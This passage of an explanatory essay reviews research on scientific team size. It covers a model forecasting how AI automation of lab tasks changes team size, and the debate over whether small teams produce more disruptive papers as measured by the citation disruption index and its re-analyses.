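With Fourie's benchmark values, a task costs a tenth as much when AI does it, and the volume of execution is proportional to its unit cost raised to the power −2.5, so it rises as the cost falls. If AI could eventually do every task, a laboratory that starts with ten members besides the leader would develop as follows.

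| Share of tasks that AI does | Volume of execution (start = 1) | Members besides the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 22 |
| 90% | 64 | 64 |
| 93% | 93 | 65 |
| 99% | 255 | 25 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

The team starts to shrink only when AI does about 93% of the tasks. If more than about 7% of the tasks will always need a person, the team never shrinks and instead grows towards a larger permanent size. On these figures, the softener laboratory would probably get bigger, because somebody has to handle the flasks.

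The growth phase depends heavily on money. At its peak the laboratory spends about fifteen times its original budget, because the leader in Fourie's model keeps buying execution as long as it is worth more than it costs. Most scientists have fixed grants. With a fixed budget in the same model, the team shrinks from the start, to nine members when AI does half the tasks and to five when it does 90%. So whether AI enlarges teams at first may depend on how funders respond.

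Fourie also holds the prices of human and AI work constant and gives the laboratory no coordination cost except the leader's limited attention, so members don't need to talk to each other any more when there are sixty-five of them than when there were ten. Adding Becker and Murphy's coordination cost, C(n), would make the growth phase smaller.

The data so far neither support nor contradict the forecast. Fourie followed 2,279 research leaders through 36,186 preprints to test the model's implication that, in the early phase, author numbers grow faster among those whose work is less physical. Through 2025, the estimate has the opposite sign to the prediction and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fourie attributes this to timing. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026, only 20% regularly used AI agents that write code, and most of the increase in use had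 come since late December 2025.

The forecast covers theoretical computer science and the combined field of algebra and number theory, the two fields in Fourie's sample with no physical work. Fourie simulates when team size would peak by extrapolating how quickly AI systems have become able to complete longer software tasks. If researchers adopted each advance immediately, the peak would come in early 2027. Allowing for delays in adoption and publication moves the median to mid-2028, with a 90% range from 2027 to 2029. Both dates assume that researchers eventually hand over every task AI can do. If the share they eventually hand over is instead somewhere between 80% and 100%, team size peaks in only half of the simulations.

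Fourie plans to test the forecast in 2030 on papers published through 2029. If AI is doing enough of the work by then and author numbers in the two fields have not peaked, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the test would not show which. The extrapolation from software to research may be wrong, or author lists may be a poor measure of a laboratory, which might run more projects with the same number of authors on each.

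## The finding that small teams disrupt more

Economic models of team size treat research output as a single quantity, which leaves open whether large teams do a different kind of work from small ones. Citations provide some evidence. Later researchers tend to cite a paper without the work it built on if it took its field in a new direction, and to cite both if it extended that work. Russell Funk, who studies management, and the sociologist Jason Owen-Smith turned this difference into a score for patents, called the disruption index. According to The Scientist, they found that universities' patents tend to be more disruptive than companies'. James Evans and two colleagues then applied the index to millions of papers in the 2019 study behind the claim that large teams are more cautious.

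### How the disruption index works

The score of a paper, F, depends on three counts of later papers. In the notation of Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, they are:

- N_F, the papers that cite F but nothing in F's reference list
- N_B, the papers that cite both F and at least one work in its reference list
- N_R, the papers that cite at least one work in the reference list but not F

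The index is

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

It runs from −1, when every later paper counted cites both F and its references, to 1, when every one cites F but not its references.

Suppose the softener team publishes its result. Six later papers cite only the softener paper, 4 cite it along with something from its reference list, and 20 cite only works from the reference list. The score is (6 − 4)/30 = 2/30, or about 0.07. Without the last 20 papers, which pull the score toward zero, it would be 2/10, or 0.2. A score near zero can therefore mean that about as many papers cite the work alone as cite it with its sources, or that it drew little attention compared with those sources.

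The main example in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) is a pair of physics papers with about the same number of citations. In 1987 Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced self-organised criticality, the idea that some systems settle by themselves into a state where a small disturbance can have effects of any size. Most later papers that cite theirs don't cite its references, and it scores 0.86, in the top 1%. In 1995 Davis and colleagues cooled sodium gas until its atoms behaved as one quantum object, a state called a Bose–Einstein condensate. Later papers nearly always cite theirs together with its predecessors, including the 1920s papers by Bose and Einstein, and it scores −0.58, in the bottom 3%.

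A paper with a low score can still be important. Wolfgang Ketterle shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics for the sodium work. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) gives the sodium paper a score of −0.55, based on newer data, and notes that another group had made a condensate from rubidium shortly before. The sodium condensate was more than a hundred times larger. Wu and his coauthors call such work "developing", as opposed to "disrupting".

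### Papers, patents and software

The researchers collected 65 million works, the figure given in news reports, but they could compare far fewer because a work needs citations before it can have a disruption score.

| Kind of work | Number compared | Period | What counts as a citation | Fall in percentile from 1 to 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 24.2 million | 1954–2014 | A reference to an earlier paper | 70 |
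| US patents | 2.5 million | 2002–2014 | An applicant's reference to an earlier patent | 30 |
| GitHub software projects | 26,900 | 2011–2014 | A main contributor's copying of another project's code | 50 |

Percentiles rank each work against others of its kind. A fall of 70 percentile points would take a paper from outscoring 85% of papers to outscoring only 15%. The decline is steady, so it does not depend on a few enormous collaborations. This matters because 98% of papers have ten or fewer authors.

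Percentiles also make small differences in the score look large, because most papers score close to zero. The average review article, which summarises other people's research, scores −0.0009, at the 46th percentile. The average research paper that those reviews cite scores 0.0008, at the 77th. So a difference of 0.0017, on a scale from −1 to 1, covers 31 percentiles.

Among solo-authored papers, 8.6% are in the most disruptive 5% of all papers, compared with 1.4% of papers from teams of ten, so a solo paper is about six times as likely to be in that group. If team size made no difference, both shares would be 5%. Dividing 8.6 by 5 shows that solo papers are 72% more likely than the average paper to be highly disruptive. Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist* (2019) reported the 72% as a comparison with teams of five, which is an easy misreading of the study's own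 wording.

Citation counts, unlike disruption, rise with team size. Teams of ten are 50% more likely to write a paper in the most cited 5%. Disruption falls more steeply with team size among highly cited papers than among papers overall.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in different decades, with citation windows from 5 to 40 years and with several variants of the index. However, larger teams also cite more references, which can lower the score by itself. Huang and Xie say that the finding reverses after correcting for this, while Lin and colleagues defend the original finding.

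The result for patents is less secure than the result for papers because it depends on whose citations are counted. The study reasonably leaves out references added by patent examiners, which are usually to competing inventions instead of the ones an inventor built on. But when an earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), used examiners' references for patents from 2009, disruption rose with team size. The software result has a different weakness. Only a tiny fraction of the 16 million projects had usable links to others, and 69% of those had a disruption score of exactly 1, which leaves little variation to explain.

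The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines, with engineering and computer science the only consistent exceptions. Wu and colleagues note that researchers in these fields publish mainly in conference proceedings, while the study's data cover only journals. The missing papers could distort the scores, but nobody can tell from these data whether the pattern would appear if the proceedings were included. Evans, however, told the *New York Times* that the pattern holds in every field, and the report, republished as Pulse Uganda's *Can big science be too big?*, lists computer science among them. The exception matters for any argument about automating AI research, which is largely computer science.

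### Checks against prizes and expert opinion

The researchers tested in several ways whether the index agrees with what scientists mean by disruptive work. In one test, they calculated it for 877 papers that had earned a Nobel Prize. The average was 0.10, a score that would put a paper in the top 2%. A few very high scores can raise an average a lot, so a typical prizewinning paper may rank lower. At least one, the sodium paper, scores near the bottom.

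They also asked 20 scholars at research universities in five countries to name papers that had disrupted their fields and papers that had developed them. The scholars named 104 disrupting papers, with an average score of 0.215, and 86 developing ones, with an average of −0.011. In a random pair with one paper from each group, the disrupting paper would have the higher score about 83% of the time. The agreement is fairly good, but the panel was small. The interviewers had also explained the distinction using the self-organised criticality and Bose–Einstein papers, so the scholars may have looked for papers like those.

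Titles provide some further support. Papers whose titles name a scientist they cite, as in "Bose–Einstein", score low on average. "Introduce" and "change" are more common in the titles of disrupting papers, and "confirm" and "endorse" in those of developing papers. More surprisingly, the nouns "tool", "device" and "technique" are associated with disruption, and "theory" and "model" with development, so a high score may often indicate a useful new method more than a new idea.

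### The same scientist in small and large teams

People who like to work alone may simply be more original. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues used author fixed effects, a statistical control that compares each person's papers with one another. They also adjusted for publication year and ten broad subject areas. Papers were still less disruptive the more coauthors they had.

The 2017 version, which used the Google Scholar profiles of 88,863 researchers, shows the size of this effect most clearly. Each additional team member was associated with a fall of 0.00027 in the disruption score when Wu and colleagues compared papers across people. The fall was 0.00018, about two-thirds as large, when they compared papers by the same person. For a scientist who moves from a team of two to a team of ten, the expected fall is therefore 8 × 0.00018, or about 0.0014. This is tiny on the full scale, but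 nearly as large as the difference in average score between review articles and the papers they review.

The 2019 analysis covers many more people but identifies them less reliably. A program had to work out which papers by "J. Smith", for example, were by the same J. Smith. When the researchers checked it against ORCID, a register that gives scientists unique identifiers, 78% of its matches were correct.

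More importantly, comparing a person's own papers controls for lasting differences between people but not for differences between projects. The softener project's chemist might write a speculative article alone in the summer and join a twelve-person field trial in the autumn. The field trial would probably be less disruptive, but because of the kind of project it is rather than the size of its team. Ten subject areas are much too broad to distinguish these projects. The researchers tried finer controls, including a statistical summary of each paper's title and abstract, and the effect hardly changed. Disruption also fell with team size both in papers with figures, which tend to report data, and in papers without them, which tend to be theoretical. But in the 2017 version the researchers acknowledge that such controls may miss detailed differences between one author's projects.

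Anita Woolley, who studies teamwork at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Scientist she found it compelling that the effect persisted after the controls. Wang and Evans, in *Research: When Small Teams Are Better Than Big Ones*, go further and conclude that team size itself matters, not how people and problems are sorted into teams. The comparison makes it unlikely that personality or talent explains most of the pattern, but it can't rule out that scientists form small teams for one kind of problem and large teams for another.

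### Older sources and later recognition

Solo authors and small teams also cite old and little-known work more often, while large teams favour recent papers that already have many citations. 7.2% of solo papers are among the 5% of papers with the oldest references, compared with 1.6% of papers by ten authors. Patents and software show the same tendency. According to the University of Chicago announcement, this difference in citations appears to be the main reason small teams disrupt more.

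However, the choice of references also affects the index directly. In the softener example, 20 later papers cited only the references. If the team had built on obscure papers that only two others went on to cite, the score would have been 2/12, or 0.17, instead of 0.07, even though the same ten papers cited the team's work. Wu makes a related point in Springer Nature Communities' *Small Teams Think Deep*. He compares papers to stars, and a disruptive paper to one that outshines its references. He reasoned that if small teams are more disruptive, they must have built on dimmer stars, and the data then confirmed it. So the habit of citing obscure work is partly a restatement of the finding that small teams disrupt more, and isn't wholly separate evidence for it.

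Papers by small teams take longer to be recognized. The researchers measured the delay with the "Sleeping Beauty index", which is high when a paper goes almost unnoticed for years and then receives a burst of citations. On average, papers by one or two authors rank twice as high on it as papers by ten. Among papers published in 1970, the more disruptive ones had fewer citations after ten years but more after thirty. Many disruptive papers were never widely cited. They were nearly always more likely than developing papers to be among the least cited tenth, regardless of team size or how long the researchers waited.

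Another kind of originality is combining ideas in new ways. One sign of it is a reference list that draws on journals seldom cited together. Such combinations become slightly more common as teams grow to about ten authors. In larger teams they become much rarer, and eventually rarer than in solo papers.

### Explanations that the study did not test

The study measured team size, citations and references. Its explanations of why large teams disrupt less come from other research or are conjectures.

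The explanation that the researchers emphasise most is that a small team has less to lose if an unusual idea fails. John Walsh, who studies innovation, told The Conversation that small teams have less money invested and fewer careers at stake. He also said it is unclear whether they start with more unconventional ideas or change direction more quickly when something unexpected turns up. Evans suggested to Physics World that small teams can't compete with large ones at extending existing work, so they have to try something else.

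Large teams also need steady funding for salaries and equipment, so they depend on a continuous series of successes. A visible failure could damage their reputation and lose them support.

Finally, members may neutralise each other's views. Wu and colleagues cite experiments and field studies in which people in larger groups produced fewer ideas, remembered less of what they had learned and were more likely to reject outside opinions. Most of these groups were not research teams, but Evans told The Conversation that consensus might have a similar effect in science, because "the common denominator, when you have a lot of people, is yesterday's hits."

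Of these explanations, only the need for agreement involves the difficulty of coordinating a team. Wang and Evans also mention coordination, saying that a large team may find it hard to follow a new lead or to win all its members over to an unconventional hypothesis. Steve Kozlowski, an organisational psychologist, told The Conversation that the burden of coordination makes very large groups less likely to achieve a breakthrough. Neither claim is based on measurements of how much time teams spent coordinating.

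One result in the study suggests that coordination is not the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues examined 477,702 papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged money from one of five large government funders, including the US National Science Foundation. Small teams with this funding were as likely as large teams to develop existing work instead of disrupting it. A grant does not make a three-person team harder to coordinate, so if coordination were the main cause, funded small teams should have kept their advantage. In Times Higher Education's *Small research teams produce 'riskier, more disruptive science'* (2019), Evans called this the study's biggest surprise. He suspects that funders choose cautious projects. Applicants may also propose safe work because they expect cautious reviewers, or they may feel bound to the plan they submitted. Some of the papers with few authors may also have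 come from large, well-funded laboratories, in which case their teams were not really small.

### Whether ideas start small and attract large teams later

Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute offered The Conversation an explanation in which team size does not affect disruption. Unconventional ideas start with a few people, and those that survive their first tests attract money and more researchers, who develop them in larger teams. Small teams would then be more disruptive only because they tend to work on ideas at an earlier stage.

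Einstein, for example, predicted gravitational waves on his own, and a century later more than 1,000 authors reported detecting them. Evans told The Conversation that the detection "could possibly have been the most conservative experiment in history". But it was conservative because it tested an old prediction, and it would have been just as conservative with a team of three, if so few people could have built the detector.

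Some evidence fits Galesic's account, but none of it is decisive. The 2019 study followed 2,640 papers by teams of three or fewer that were highly cited but late to be recognised. Over time, a growing share of the papers citing them came from larger teams. Large teams taking up small teams' ideas would produce this pattern, but so would the general growth in team size. The share of all papers with three or fewer authors fell from 91% in 1954 to 37% in 2014.

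Milojević (2014), in *Principles of scientific research team formation and evolution*, reproduced fifty years of team sizes with a model in which some teams stay small and others start small and add members. The more productive the existing members have been, the more new ones they attract. The model covers how teams grow but not how old their ideas are. *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly* (2016) is closer to Galesic's point. It found that large teams typically concentrate on topics that are already large, though not in biomedicine.

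Author fixed effects do not help here, because one scientist can take part in both stages. The microbiologist might publish a strange observation with her student and then, once it is confirmed, recruit ten colleagues to develop it. Comparing her papers would show her work becoming less disruptive as her team grew, even though the larger team did not cause the change. A better test would compare small and large teams that took up the same idea at the same stage. If Galesic is right, they would be about equally disruptive, and splitting a large team into several small ones would do little to increase disruption unless the small teams also worked on newer ideas.

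## Re-analyses of the small-team finding

Researchers who repeat the 2019 comparison, including its critics, also find that the average disruption score across all papers falls as teams grow. They disagree about what this decline means. Larger teams' papers also tend to differ from smaller teams' in the length of their reference lists, how many citations they receive and how soon they receive them. Each of these differences can change the disruption index by itself, so how researchers interpret the decline depends on how they adjust for them.

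### How a longer reference list changes the score

The softener team's paper scored about 0.07, with six later papers citing it alone, four citing it along with its references and 20 citing only the references. Suppose the team had added one more reference, a popular guide to measuring plastic softeners. Two of the six papers also cite the guide, so they now count as citing both. Another 30 papers cite the guide and nothing else in this example, so the number that cite only the references rises from 20 to 50. The score becomes

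(4 − 6) / (4 + 6 + 50) = −2/60 ≈ −0.03

The softener research has not changed, and the same ten papers cite it, but it now counts as slightly developing instead of slightly disrupting.

The added reference has two effects. Moving the two papers would by itself have lowered the score to −2/30, or −0.07. Adding the 30 papers would by itself have halved the original score to 0.03, because a larger denominator brings any score closer to zero. This raises a score that is already negative, so longer reference lists should lower the average score only up to a point. Huang and Xie found this pattern in an October 2026 preprint, using 47 million publications from OpenAlex. The average falls steeply as lists lengthen, turns negative at about 11 references, reaches its minimum at about 30 and then levels off just below zero.

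To test whether this pattern could arise without real differences in disruption, Huang and Xie shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number each paper gives and receives almost exactly the same. The score still fell by 0.0141 between the shortest lists and the minimum, compared with 0.0165 in the real data. So about 85% of the fall can occur in a network that contains no information about disruption. The shuffling also removes nearly all cases where a later paper cites both a work and its references, so the shuffled average approaches zero without becoming negative. Huang and Xie acknowledge that real scores may still contain some information.

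Reference lists have also grown. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) report in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Researchers also publish more papers each year, and the total number of citations doubles roughly every 14 years. Recent papers therefore tend to have lower disruption scores, and they also tend to have larger teams, so anyone who pools several decades could mistake the effect of time for an effect of team size.

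Petersen and colleagues tested the effect of reference-list length within one journal, *PNAS*, which in 2011 began to offer a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. The editors handled both formats the same way, and the articles had similar numbers of authors and citations, but the long articles averaged 57 references and the others 41. The long articles' disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in reference-list length accounted for the whole gap. Authors chose the format, so the long articles may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to see why those differences would make them both less disruptive and less developing.

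It is less certain whether reference lists explain the difference between small and large teams. Huang and Xie estimate that, among papers from the same decade, each additional author is associated with between a third and half of an additional reference. But their averages don't rise steadily with team size. In every period they examined, solo papers had longer lists on average than papers by two to five authors. In the 1980s, for example, solo papers averaged 24.7 references, papers by four authors 20.1, and papers by ten or more authors 22.3. A few solo review articles with hundreds of references could raise the solo average a lot. Over the whole database, solo papers are also the most likely to have very short lists, and papers with very short lists have the highest scores. So list length probably contributes to the difference between teams, but not simply because larger teams cite more.

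### Controls and the citation window

Petersen and colleagues also looked at team size directly, in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. They measured each article's score relative to others in the same journal and year, and used a regression to hold constant the numbers of references and citations. They counted only citations from the first five years after publication.

With these adjustments, the score rose slightly with team size from three authors upward, and the effect of team size turned from negative to positive at about eight authors. The difference between teams of 2 and teams of 25 was 0.09 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random paper from the higher-scoring group would outscore one from the lower-scoring group about 52.5% of the time, instead of 50%. Petersen and colleagues consider this too small to matter when deciding how large a team should be.

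Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that the positive effect comes from the five-year citation window. Wu was the first author of the 2019 study. The three reproduced the positive result for papers from 2015, then ran the same regression on papers from other years, always counting citations up to 2020. The effect of team size became negative at a window of about ten years and stayed negative for papers from 2000 and 1995, which had 20 and 25 years to collect citations.

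This comparison alone would not be convincing, because older papers differ from newer ones in more than their citation windows. But Lin and colleagues also scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 using two windows. Larger teams again appeared more disruptive after five years, but less disruptive after twenty. This is probably because small teams' papers take longer to be recognised, as the 2019 study had found. The softener paper's early readers might be other specialists, who know the earlier work and cite it too. People from other fields who discover the paper a decade later are more likely to cite it alone.

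The positive effect that Petersen and colleagues reported depends on their controls for references and citations as well as on the short window. When Huang and Xie used no controls, the score fell with team size at every window they tried, including two and five years. Lin and colleagues kept Petersen and colleagues' controls when they lengthened the window, so longer reference lists alone cannot explain their negative result. Like Petersen and colleagues, however, they compared papers by different people.

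### Comparing 320 versions of the analysis

Each side in this exchange could show that the other's result depends on a particular choice. In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) therefore tested every combination of the choices on which the 2019 study and Petersen and colleagues differ, along with some alternative versions of the index. A multiverse analysis runs a regression for every defensible way of analysing the same data, to show how much the result depends on the analyst's choices.

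They used papers from 2000 to 2005 in the Web of Science. Missing references can distort the index badly, so they kept only the papers whose references were all in the database, about 187,000 out of 8.6 million. Further exclusions left 108,322. About half of these are in biology and a third in medicine, and almost none are in engineering or the social sciences, so the results provide little evidence about those fields.

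On these papers, the 2019 study's model gives an effect of −0.024 standard deviations per additional team member, and Petersen and colleagues' model gives +0.006. The two sides would therefore disagree even if they used the same data. Of the 320 models, 222 give a statistically significant negative effect, 38 give a significant positive one, and 60 give no significant effect. The following table shows how much each choice changes the estimate on average.

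| Choice | Average change in the effect, in standard deviations per added member |
|---|---|
| Comparing each author's own papers | −0.0075 |
| Controlling for citation count | +0.0049 |
| Controlling for reference count | +0.0013 |
| Counting a later paper as citing both only if it cites at least five of the references, instead of one | +0.0077 |
| Counting citations up to 2023 instead of for five years | +0.0017 |
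| Excluding papers with extremely many citations or references | +0.0007 |

Longer citation windows made the estimate slightly more positive on average, whereas Lin and colleagues found that they made it negative. This suggests that the window matters less, or less consistently, than their reply implies. It does not refute their result for papers from 2005, because the averages in the table mix models with and without the other controls, and the sample is much narrower.

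#### Why author fixed effects matter

Author fixed effects, which compare papers by the same person, are among the largest influences on the estimate. Leibel and Bornmann insist on including them because unusually creative people may prefer to work in small groups.

But in that case, comparing papers by the same author should bring the negative effect closer to zero. In the 2017 version of the original study, this comparison shrank the effect by about a third. In Leibel and Bornmann's data, it makes the effect more negative. Taken at face value, this means that people who usually work in larger teams write somewhat more disruptive papers than people who usually work in smaller ones, which partly hides the effect of team size when researchers compare papers by different people.

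Part of the change may come from how the method counts papers. The within-author regression includes a paper once for each of its authors in the sample, so a paper by ten people can count ten times and a solo paper only once. If the effect of team size differs between small and large teams, this weighting would change the estimate even if differences in talent played no role.

#### Whether to control for references

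Longer reference lists change the score mechanically. Controlling for reference count is right if the count is a confounder, meaning that it distorts the comparison without being part of how team size affects research. Suppose that the chemist and the statistician on the softener project each add ten references to standard methods in their own fields. The score changes but the idea is no less original, so the analyst should remove this difference.

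Reference count could also be a mediator, a step through which team size has its effect. Suppose instead that the microbiologist, working alone, notices something so odd that hardly anyone has written about it. She has little to cite, so her reference list is short. If small teams are more likely to pursue such observations, their short reference lists are part of what makes them disruptive, and comparing only papers with equally long lists would remove some of the effect being measured. Leibel and Bornmann's example is the 2005 paper in which the physicist Jorge Hirsch introduced the h-index, now a common measure of a researcher's output. It cites only six works and started a new line of research.

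Both probably happen, and citation data cannot separate them. In Leibel and Bornmann's sample, however, controlling for references changes the estimate by only 0.0013 on average, so the choice of whether to control for them makes little difference there.

They treat citation count as a clear confounder, arguing that many citations do not by themselves make a paper disruptive. This seems less clear than they suggest. A larger team may earn more citations because more people present the work at conferences, in which case citations are partly a result of team size. But citation count strongly affects how far a disruption score can get from zero, so not controlling for it seems worse.

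#### The 60 models that remain

Leibel and Bornmann then discarded every model that lacks author fixed effects or a control for citations, or that uses a five-year window. This excluded both the original 2019 model and Petersen and colleagues' model. Of the 60 remaining models, 58 show a significant negative effect and none shows a significant positive one.

The effects are very small. The average is −0.0091 standard deviations per additional member, and the largest is −0.0154. The smallest is practically zero and comes from the original index with a ten-year window, about the length at which Lin and colleagues saw the sign change. For a scientist who moves from a team of two to a team of seven, the average estimate implies a fall of about 5% of a standard deviation. The difference between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption is 30% of a standard deviation, so the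 author matters much more than the size of the team.

The count of 58 significant results somewhat overstates the certainty. The within-author regressions include papers several times, which makes the margins of error too narrow, as Leibel and Bornmann admit. Requiring author fixed effects also makes negative estimates more likely, although Leibel and Bornmann had good reasons for this choice that don't depend on the result. They conclude that small and large teams contribute about equally to disruptive and developing research. Their study appeared in *Quantitative Science Studies* in 2026. LMU Munich's announcement, *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2026), describes the effects as too small to support far-reaching recommendations for science policy.

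This weakens the original finding less than it seems to. In the index's own units, the average estimate is about 0.00012 per additional team member, compared with 0.00018 in the 2017 version of the original study when comparing papers by the same person. The estimate was always small, and it looked large in 2019 mainly because it was expressed in percentiles.

### Equalising the reference lists

Huang and Xie go further than the earlier critics and argue that larger teams are clearly more disruptive. For their first piece of evidence, they randomly deleted references from team-written papers until the reference lists at each team size had nearly the same distribution of lengths as those of solo papers. They then recalculated the standard index.

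Disruption fell with team size in the original data and rose with team size after the deletions. This held for citation windows of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 years, and with no time limit. The main comparison uses papers from before 1990, since only those could have 30 years of citations, but Huang and Xie got similar results with shorter windows for newer papers.

The consistency across windows is impressive, but deleting references at random can bias the comparison. A paper with only ten references probably cites the ten works closest to it, and later authors often cite those works too. A team paper with thirty references cites its ten closest predecessors and twenty less important works. If Huang and Xie keep ten of the thirty at random, they will on average delete two-thirds of the close predecessors. Fewer later papers will then appear to cite both the team's paper and its sources, so the paper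 will look more disruptive than one that had ten references to begin with. Huang and Xie delete references only from papers by two or more authors, so the deletion can produce at least part of the reversal.

In the 1970s and 1980s, solo papers had the longest reference lists on average of any team size. If Huang and Xie matched the lists across all decades at once, as their description suggests, they may also have shortened the larger teams' lists too much for papers from before 1990. They present the exercise as a diagnosis of the index, not as an estimate of the effect of team size.

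A simpler approach is to compare papers with the same number of references. In their reply to Huang and Xie, also a preprint of October 2026, Lin and colleagues did this with 9.4 million journal articles published up to 2015. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, those with several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in the most developing 5%, and the difference was greatest for teams of ten or more. They also found no consistent relationship between reference count and the standard index among papers by teams of the same size.

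This is evidence against the claim that reference lists explain everything, but it covers only the developing end of the scale. A paper needs many citations relative to its references to get a strongly negative score. Otherwise, the papers that cite only its references keep its score near zero. Larger teams receive more citations, so more of their papers can reach the most developing 5%. For the same reason, more might reach the most disruptive 5%, but Lin and colleagues don't report that comparison.

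### An index that uses one reference at a time

Huang and Xie's second piece of evidence is a new measure, the one-reference disruption index. They calculate a separate disruption score for a paper against each of its references, then average the scores. In Lin and colleagues' notation, the score against a single reference is

d = (N − 2a) / (N + b)

where N is the number of later papers that cite the paper, a is how many of them also cite the reference, and b is the number that cite the reference but not the paper. An additional reference adds another score to the average but no longer adds its citing papers to one common denominator.

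On this index, the average rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. It rises in all four broad fields Huang and Xie examined (health, life, physical and social sciences) and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The size of the rise is uncertain, because a figure note in the supplement gives it as 0.019 instead of 0.06, with no explanation of the difference. The index has a standard deviation of about 0.15 across papers, so the rise is about 0.4 or 0.13 standard deviations. Even the smaller estimate is larger than the effect Petersen and colleagues found.

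#### The test against recognised breakthroughs

To show that the new index measures something real, Huang and Xie tested it on six sets of papers that experts had recognised as important. The sets include papers that earned a Nobel Prize, a Turing Award (for computer science) or a Lasker Award (for medicine), and "Test of Time" papers that computer scientists later judged to have had lasting influence. For each set, they calculated how often a random recognised paper scores above a random ordinary one. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the recognised paper always scores higher.

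| Recognised papers | Number | Standard index | One-reference index | Reference count alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Lasker Awards | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Test of Time awards | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

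The new index does far better than the standard index on every set, and on two of them the standard index does worse than chance. That is a problem for the standard index if breakthroughs should be disruptive. But experts choose papers for their importance, and important work can develop existing ideas, as did the work on the sodium condensate that helped to earn a Nobel Prize. A measure that places nearly all prizewinning papers at the disruptive end may be measuring importance instead of disruption.

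Prize-winning papers also have far more citations than ordinary papers, so an index that merely rose with citations would do well on all six sets.

#### How citations affect the new index

A small calculation shows that the new index does rise with citations. In the example, a reference has 20 citations in total, and a tenth of the papers that cite the team's paper also cite this reference. Only the number of citations to the team's paper changes.

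| Citations to the paper (N) | Cite both (a) | Cite only the reference (b) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 19 | 8/29 = 0.28 |
| 20 | 2 | 18 | 16/38 = 0.42 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 80/110 = 0.73 |

In each row, nine out of ten authors who cite the team's paper don't cite its reference, yet the score more than doubles as the paper gains citations. With 100 citations, the paper would score at least 0.6 against this reference even if every paper that cited the reference also cited the team's paper.

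Lin and colleagues derive the general rule that a paper can get a negative score only against a reference with more than half as many citations as the paper itself has. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, and Huang and Xie give all of them equal weight, so the obscure works can outweigh the famous ones. Longer lists tend to contain more obscure works, and Lin and colleagues found that the new index rises with reference count among papers with the same team size. Huang and Xie also report a rise over much of the range, and they claim only to have removed the mechanical penalty for citing more, not every connection with reference count. The standard index favours small teams because it penalises long reference lists, which larger teams more often have. Huang and Xie's index could instead favour larger teams by rewarding long lists.

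The sodium condensate paper, for example, scores −0.59 against the rubidium experiment that preceded it, which has over 5,000 citations, so most papers that cite the sodium paper also cite the rubidium one. Against an optical trap paper with about 150 citations, it scores +0.96. Its average score over its references is +0.61, which makes a paper that clearly extended an earlier discovery appear strongly disruptive. Of 511 Nobel papers, 107 have negative scores on the standard index, and 106 of those have positive scores on the new one.

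Lin and colleagues also looked at why the new index identifies Nobel papers so well. In their sample, it scored 0.97 on the test and the standard index scored 0.78. When they ignored the minus signs on the standard index, so that a strongly developing paper counted as much as a strongly disrupting one, it scored 0.89. More than half of the new index's advantage therefore disappears when the standard index measures how unusual a paper was, regardless of direction.

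Huang and Xie tested reference count as a simple alternative, and the last column of their results shows that it cannot identify the recognised papers. They did not test citation count in the same way. Neither their paper nor its supplement compares large and small teams at equal citation counts, on either the new index or the balanced version of the old one. Huang and Xie also define a version that gives highly cited references more weight, which would answer part of Lin and colleagues' criticism, but all their reported results use equal weights.

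The omission matters because team papers get about twice as many citations as solo papers. In the example above, going from 10 citations to 20 raises the score by about 0.15, while the difference between solo papers and teams of ten or more is at most 0.06. Citations could easily produce the result, but this doesn't prove that they do, because the example's numbers are invented and real reference lists vary a lot.

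Huang and Xie left out papers that nobody had cited, a choice that works against their own conclusion. In the broader set they checked, uncited papers made up 39% of solo papers and 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors. An uncited paper scores zero on the new index as long as somebody has cited its references. Including these papers would therefore lower the solo average the most and make large teams look even better, but only because more people cite large teams' papers.

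One comparison in their preprint doesn't use disruption scores. Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades. This suggests that larger teams are well represented among major discoveries, though a single paper with a thousand authors would raise the average of 500 papers by two. The comparison also doesn't show whether the discoveries opened new directions or completed old ones.

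### What is left of the finding

Researchers using different databases keep finding that the standard index falls with team size when they compare papers without controls. When they compare each person's own papers, hold citations constant and wait at least ten years after publication, most of the fall disappears, but a small negative effect usually remains. I trust that estimate more than the larger one from 2019 or the reversal from 2026, mainly because only it accounts for both authors and citations. None of these re-analyses examined patents or software, so the 2019 results for those remain as uncertain as before.

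Huang and Xie's claim that large teams are more disruptive could still be right. A useful test would compare papers with similar numbers of citations by the same authors, using both the equally weighted and the citation-weighted versions of their index. If disruption still rose with team size, even a small advantage for small teams would be hard to defend.

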